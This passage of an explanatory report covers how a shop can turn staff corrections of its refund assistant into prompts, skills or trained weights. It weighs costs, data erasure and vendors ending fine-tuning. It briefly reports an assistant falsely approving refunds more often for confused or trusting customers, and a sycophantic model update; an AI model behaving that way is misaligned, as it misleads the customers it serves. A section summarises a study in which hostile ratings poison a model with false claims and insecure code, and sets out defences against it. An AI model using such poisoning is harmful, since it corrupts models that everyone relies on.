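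Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected problems, and acknowledge that their simulated ratings don't represent real users in every setting. Their results show that such targeting is possible, but not how often it would happen with real customers.

At the shop, 2% of the 300 daily refund conversations is six. A random review of 30 conversations a day would miss all six on more than half of days, so the shop should also review extra conversations with customers who seem confused or unusually trusting, and compare the rate of false approvals between groups of customers.

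### Deliberate abuse of feedback

Some people will give false feedback on purpose. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that ratings from an ordinary user can change a model for everyone. When 10% of 2,000 training examples were hostile, a model with 7 billion weights chose a false claim about invented things in 51% to 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. The effect on false facts was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 examples were hostile, it repeated the false claim in only 16% of answers. Insecure programming habits transferred more easily and appeared in 60% of its open-ended answers to programming tasks.

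In multiple-choice tests with false financial news, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of hostile ratings, not on their share of the data. The shop therefore can't rely on honest feedback to dilute them. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so an ordinary benchmark wouldn't reveal the attack.

Hillel and colleagues didn't test any defences, but the shop has several reasonable ones:

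- **Review:** An employee checks every correction before it affects other people. Customers' ratings only help choose which conversations to review and never enter the training data directly.
- **Limits:** Each account can contribute only a few examples to a training run. This makes abuse harder for one person, though not for a coordinated group.
- **Provenance:** The shop records which account each correction came from, and when, so it can find and remove everything from a suspicious source.
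- **Tests:** Before release, the shop checks the new model on facts and policies it already knows, using open questions as well as multiple choice.

### Deleting customers' data

The input in a corrected example may include a customer's name, address, order and reason for wanting a refund. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have a company erase their personal data. How easily the shop can erase it depends on where it stored the correction.

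The shop deletes the record from the example store. A prompt or skill should contain only the general rule, but if someone has pasted in a customer's message as an illustration, the shop can search for and remove it. Regression tests are easier to overlook because they contain copies of real messages, as do logs and backups.

The shop can't search the model's weights for a customer's name, and deleting the training example doesn't remove its effect on the weights. The model may have learned nothing specific about the customer, but the shop can't assume that. A single deletion request could therefore require the shop to retrain the model from an earlier saved copy, as when it withdraws a trained correction.

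Personal details are much easier to remove before an edit is saved than afterward. The interface can replace "Ms Larsen" with "[customer]" and the order number with "[order]", then show the employee the cleaned version to check. Automatic replacement can miss details such as a rare illness given as the reason for a return. The same applies to customers' messages that the shop uses for context distillation, even if nobody has edited the replies.

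Provenance records create a privacy problem because they show who made each correction, which makes them a record of employees' work too. The shop can label edits with codes, store the key separately, and give access only to the people who investigate abuse or settle conflicts.

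## Deciding when to move a correction from prompt to weights

Once the shop has approved a correction for everyone, it can keep the correction in the system prompt or a skill, or train it into the weights. The decision rule below combines the results of the experiments described so far, but nobody has tested the rule as a whole.

### A decision rule

1. If the correction contains a fact that may change, put the fact in a file or database that the assistant reads. Zheng and colleagues' larger model answered much better from a text than from an adapter trained on it.
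2. If staff are still changing the rule's wording or scope, keep it as text. A student model copies its teacher's mistakes, and withdrawing one trained correction usually means retraining on the others.
3. If the assistant follows the text well enough, leave it there. If it doesn't, merge duplicate rules and remove contradictions before considering training.
4. If the rule applies only rarely, put it in a skill. Rare situations supply few conversations to train on, and it takes a long time to measure how often the assistant fails in them.
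5. If the rule is stable, often needed and still poorly followed, and has passed held-back tests inside and outside its scope, train it in. Then test the new model with and without the text, because restoring a trained instruction can do harm.

The evidence is strongest for the first two steps. The fourth is based mostly on arithmetic, and no experiment has measured how often a rule has to apply before training is worthwhile.

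| Correction | Place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Only staff can approve refunds," followed in 99.9% of refund conversations | System prompt | It already works |
| The same rule, followed in 95% and unchanged for months | Weights | It fails 15 times a day |
| "Staff reply within two working days" | File | The period may change |
| "Pass exchanges to staff," while managers still disagree about which ones | System prompt | The scope isn't settled |
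| Steps for a recalled kettle, needed three times a week | Skill | Few conversations need it |

In the second row, training helps only if the shop can find a better teacher, because a distilled student would also copy the current teacher's 5% of failures. The shop can start by giving the teacher only the rules that apply to each conversation. It can also discard replies that fail the refund tests and train on the rest. If the teacher still often breaks the rule when the prompt contains no other rules, the shop needs employees' edits.

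### What the text costs

This example uses a price of 2 dollars per million input tokens, which OpenAI charged for GPT-6.2 Sol on December 1, 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). At 50,000 calls a day, a 100-token instruction adds 5 million tokens a day, which cost 10 dollars. A 20,000-token prompt adds a billion, which cost 2,000 dollars.

Most shops would pay less because of caching. When many calls begin with exactly the same text, the supplier can store its computation for that text and charge less for reusing it. TecAdmin lists a cached price of 10 cents per million tokens for the same model, a twentieth of the full price. To benefit, the shop has to put the fixed rules first, before the customer's conversation. Some calls will still miss the cache, for example after someone edits a rule near the top.

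| Text in every call | Daily cost, no caching | Daily cost, 90% of tokens cached | Daily cost, all cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund rule, 16 tokens | $1.60 | $0.23 | $0.08 |
| An instruction of 100 tokens | $10 | $1.45 | $0.50 |
| A prompt of 20,000 tokens | $2,000 | $290 | $100 |

Training replaces this cost with others. Let $N$ be the number of calls a day, $T$ the number of tokens that training removes from the prompt, and $c$ the average price per token. Let $F$ be the cost of one round of training and testing, $D$ the number of days until the next round, and $s$ the extra daily cost of serving a separate model. Training saves money if

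$$N\,T\,c>\frac{F}{D}+s.$$

Suppose staff cost 50 dollars an hour. They spend 40 hours preparing and checking the training data and 14.5 hours grading 870 test conversations, and computing costs 275 dollars, so $F$ is 3,000 dollars. If the shop retrains every 90 days and serving the model costs an extra 100 dollars a day, the right-hand side is about 133 dollars a day. A real shop would need to replace these assumed figures with its own.

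Without caching, training saves more than it costs once it removes about 1,300 tokens from the prompt. That threshold rises to about 9,200 tokens when 90% of the tokens are cached, and to about 26,700 when all of them are, which is more than the whole 20,000-token prompt. The shop also has to leave facts and unsettled rules in the prompt. If they make up half of it, training saves 145 dollars a day at 90% caching, barely more than it costs.

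Switching to a cheaper model may save more. GPT-6 Luna costs 10 cents per million input tokens, so the 20,000-token prompt would cost 100 dollars a day even without caching. But a cheaper model may follow fewer of the rules, so the shop would have to run its tests on it first.

The token price of a short rule hardly matters. If training raised compliance with the refund rule from 95% to 99%, it would prevent 12 failures a day, which at 40 dollars each would cost 480 dollars, compared with 1.60 dollars for the rule's text in the prompt. The shop would therefore train in the refund rule to improve reliability, and would have reason to train to save on token costs only if the prompt were long.

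### When the base model changes

The calculation also depends on how long the trained model will stay available, because suppliers regularly retire models. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same day as their base model. Going by the dates in OpenAI's model names and on its deprecations page, GPT-4.1 has 21 months between release and shutdown, GPT-5 has 16, and GPT-5.4 nano has just over 12.

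The shop can copy its prompts, skills and fact files to a new model in minutes, but it then has to retest them, because a prompt made from one model's mistakes helps another model less. It has to train any weight correction again from stored examples, instructions and tests, because the new model has different weights. These are often in blocks of a different size, so an old adapter may not fit, and if it does, it may have a different effect.

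It may not need to repeat everything. The shop could proceed in this order:

1. Run the refund tests on the new model with no refund rule. If it passes them reliably, the correction may be unnecessary.
2. If it fails, add the rule as text and run the tests again.
3. If the new model still breaks the rule too often, train it in. The new model, with the rule in its prompt, should write or score the training replies, because the old model's replies carry its habits and mistakes.

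This is another reason to keep the written rule after training. Without it, the shop would have to infer the rule again from old edits.

A provider can also change the model without the shop doing anything. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), Google automatically sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models from December 1, 2026. The shop's software keeps working, but the answers may be different, so the shop should schedule its tests for that date. TecAdmin also points out that an open model on the shop's own server never has to be retired. A correction trained into such a model lasts as long as the shop likes, but the shop has to maintain the server and misses the improvements in newer models.

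### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning platform

The option to train can disappear quickly. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed fine-tuning to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. From July 2, it also excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers were to lose access to new training jobs on January 6, 2027, the date still listed on OpenAI's deprecations page in mid-November. According to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), OpenAI has since moved the cutoff to December 15, 2026.

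Existing fine-tuned models still run, but OpenAI will shut down many of them on January 14, 2027, when it retires GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions. It gave three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires less. If the shop finished training on GPT-4.1 mini on December 14, it could use the fine-tuned model for 31 days, and the 3,000 dollars for training and testing would come to 97 dollars a day instead of 33.

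OpenAI also scheduled two related services to end on November 30, 2026. Evals, which stored and ran tests, became read-only a month earlier, and OpenAI directs its users to Promptfoo, another testing tool. Reusable prompts let developers store a prompt with OpenAI and refer to it from their software. OpenAI advises them to move the text into their own code. A shop that kept its rules, tests and trained model with OpenAI therefore had to move the rules and tests and prepare to replace the model within a few weeks.

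In *Auto-Tune*, McKay (2026) reports that OpenAI told developers by email it was ending fine-tuning because its newest models are capable enough to make most of it unnecessary. This was a change from OpenAI's 2025 report *AI in the Enterprise*, which, Tessl notes, made fine-tuning one of seven core lessons and compared it to having a suit tailored.

Developers on OpenAI's forum objected to the company winding down fine-tuning. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one said that a prompt and document search weren't enough to give a character a consistent personality. Another wanted accurate answers in a specific profession and found general models inadequate. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer asked whether the money and computing spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted once OpenAI retired the base model, and complained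 that customers could fine-tune very few models anyway. None of these posts includes a test comparing a good prompt with a trained model, so they show what customers valued but not whether they needed fine-tuning to get it.

### Whether prompts are enough

OpenAI's argument has some merit. Even McKay, who disagrees with it, accepts that new models can do much of what used to require fine-tuning. In 2022, developers fine-tuned models to produce reliable JSON, a structured data format, but now they just ask for it in the prompt. Fine-tuning for the refund rule could also become unnecessary if the next model checks the order record before it mentions an approval.

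McKay bases his case against relying on prompts on his work at CopilotKit, where he helps customers deploy agents. He has seen system prompts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Teams built them by adding a few hundred words after every error, and each addition made sense at the time. He argues that models don't reliably follow such prompts, which agrees with the measurements of long lists of rules. He also points out that suppliers have an incentive to keep customers on large general models. His figures come from unnamed customers, and he didn't measure how well their prompts worked or whether training would have done better.

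In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern (2026) objects more fundamentally that a prompt mostly helps a model locate something it learned in training. If nothing in training resembles what the user wants, more examples in the prompt won't supply it. As evidence, he reports that a chatbot given 100,000 tokens of his writing still can't write like him. He calls an hour spent correcting such a model "an hour down the drain", because its weights stay fixed and the corrections don't help for long.

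Gwern proposes a model for each user that keeps training on that person's messages, documents and corrections. When the model's prediction of what the person would want is uncertain, it sends them a question, then trains on the answer so that it needn't repeat the question. The number of questions should fall to a few hard ones a day. To limit forgetting, training would mix in a small amount of older, general data. He expects a good system to cost more than 1,000 dollars a month per user, which might suit a chief executive but not every employee of the shop.

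This is a proposal by the founder of a company that wants to build such a system, and he reports no trial of it. He concedes that models often learn less from training on a text than from reading it in the prompt, and suggests also training on paraphrases of the text and questions about it. He considers forgetting largely solved for large models. The losses that Wang, Zhao and colleagues measured after four rounds of training are a reason to test his claim before relying on it.

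Gwern and OpenAI may each be right about different corrections. An employee can state the refund rule in one sentence, and a program can check most of what it requires. A writer's style is much harder to describe, so a prompt may leave out what matters most. If the shop wants its assistant to write like its best employee, it could compare a prompt containing a style guide and thirty sample replies with an adapter trained on several thousand of her replies. It could then measure how much she edits new drafts from each, without telling her which method produced them.

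### Services that still train models

Other companies still offer training. McKay describes Tinker, which Thinking Machines launched in October 2025, as a service for fine-tuning open models with adapters. Thinking Machines runs the computers and handles crashes, while the customer controls the training procedure. With that control, the shop could use methods such as on-policy distillation, but it would need someone who can program them.

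AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announces a service that offers supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning and charges only for use. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, Microsoft's davevoutila (2026) said in February that existing customers could keep training both models on Microsoft Foundry. Microsoft had also promised to keep running fine-tuned models for a time after retiring their base models, which would give the shop longer to retrain.

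In 2025, the company behind the code editor Cursor reported that it repeatedly updates its autocomplete model based on whether programmers accept or reject the suggestions. This works partly because programmers see each suggestion and react at once, whereas the shop's customers can't check an approval on the spot.

McKay wants developers to be able to turn on something similar with a single setting. The supplier would train a small model on the developer's traffic, compare it with the previous version on live requests, keep the better one and repeat. He acknowledges that a model trained carelessly on its own output learns its own mistakes, so the system would need graded outputs and a test before each release. The test would also need to measure something other than user approval, since OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update looked good even though the update was sycophantic.

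### What a complete system would still need

Parts of the path from an employee's edit to the weights already exist. According to McKay, OpenPipe turns production logs into specialised models, and Portkey has a private beta that collects a customer's traffic and can retrain a model daily, weekly or monthly. He says none of the deployments he visits uses any of these tools. Research systems cover other parts of the path.

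| System | Starts from | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | A user's edits | A written preference in the prompt |
| FLARE | Users' comments | Facts and guidelines in the assistant's input |
| SkillClaw | Conversations from many users | Skills tested overnight |
| Dong and colleagues' training loop | Records of games | Written lessons, then new weights |
| Portkey's private beta | A customer's traffic | A regularly retrained model |

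None of these covers the full path from a person's edit to a readable rule, regression tests, a weight update, and transfer to a new base model. Dong and colleagues come closest to combining text and training, but their lessons come from games, and their loop trains every lesson into the weights without first checking whether it would work well enough as text.

One missing piece is a way to carry the scope of a correction into training. If the employee chooses "all refund requests" under her edited reply, that choice should determine which conversations the training is meant to change and which it should leave alone. C3PO uses GPT-4 to infer the scope from a sentence of feedback. A way to decide when to train is also missing. The shop's software could track how often each rule applies, how often the assistant breaks it and when staff last changed it, but the thresholds for training would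 be guesses until someone compared them in service.

The last part is a record that stays with the correction. For the refund rule, it would contain the original edits, the current wording, the approved scope, the tests, and the versions of the base model and adapter that include the rule. When the shop trained the rule into the weights, its software would use the record to find which copy of the text to remove from the prompt. If the adapter failed or the supplier retired the base model, the software could use the record to restore the text at once, while staff decided whether to train the rule again.
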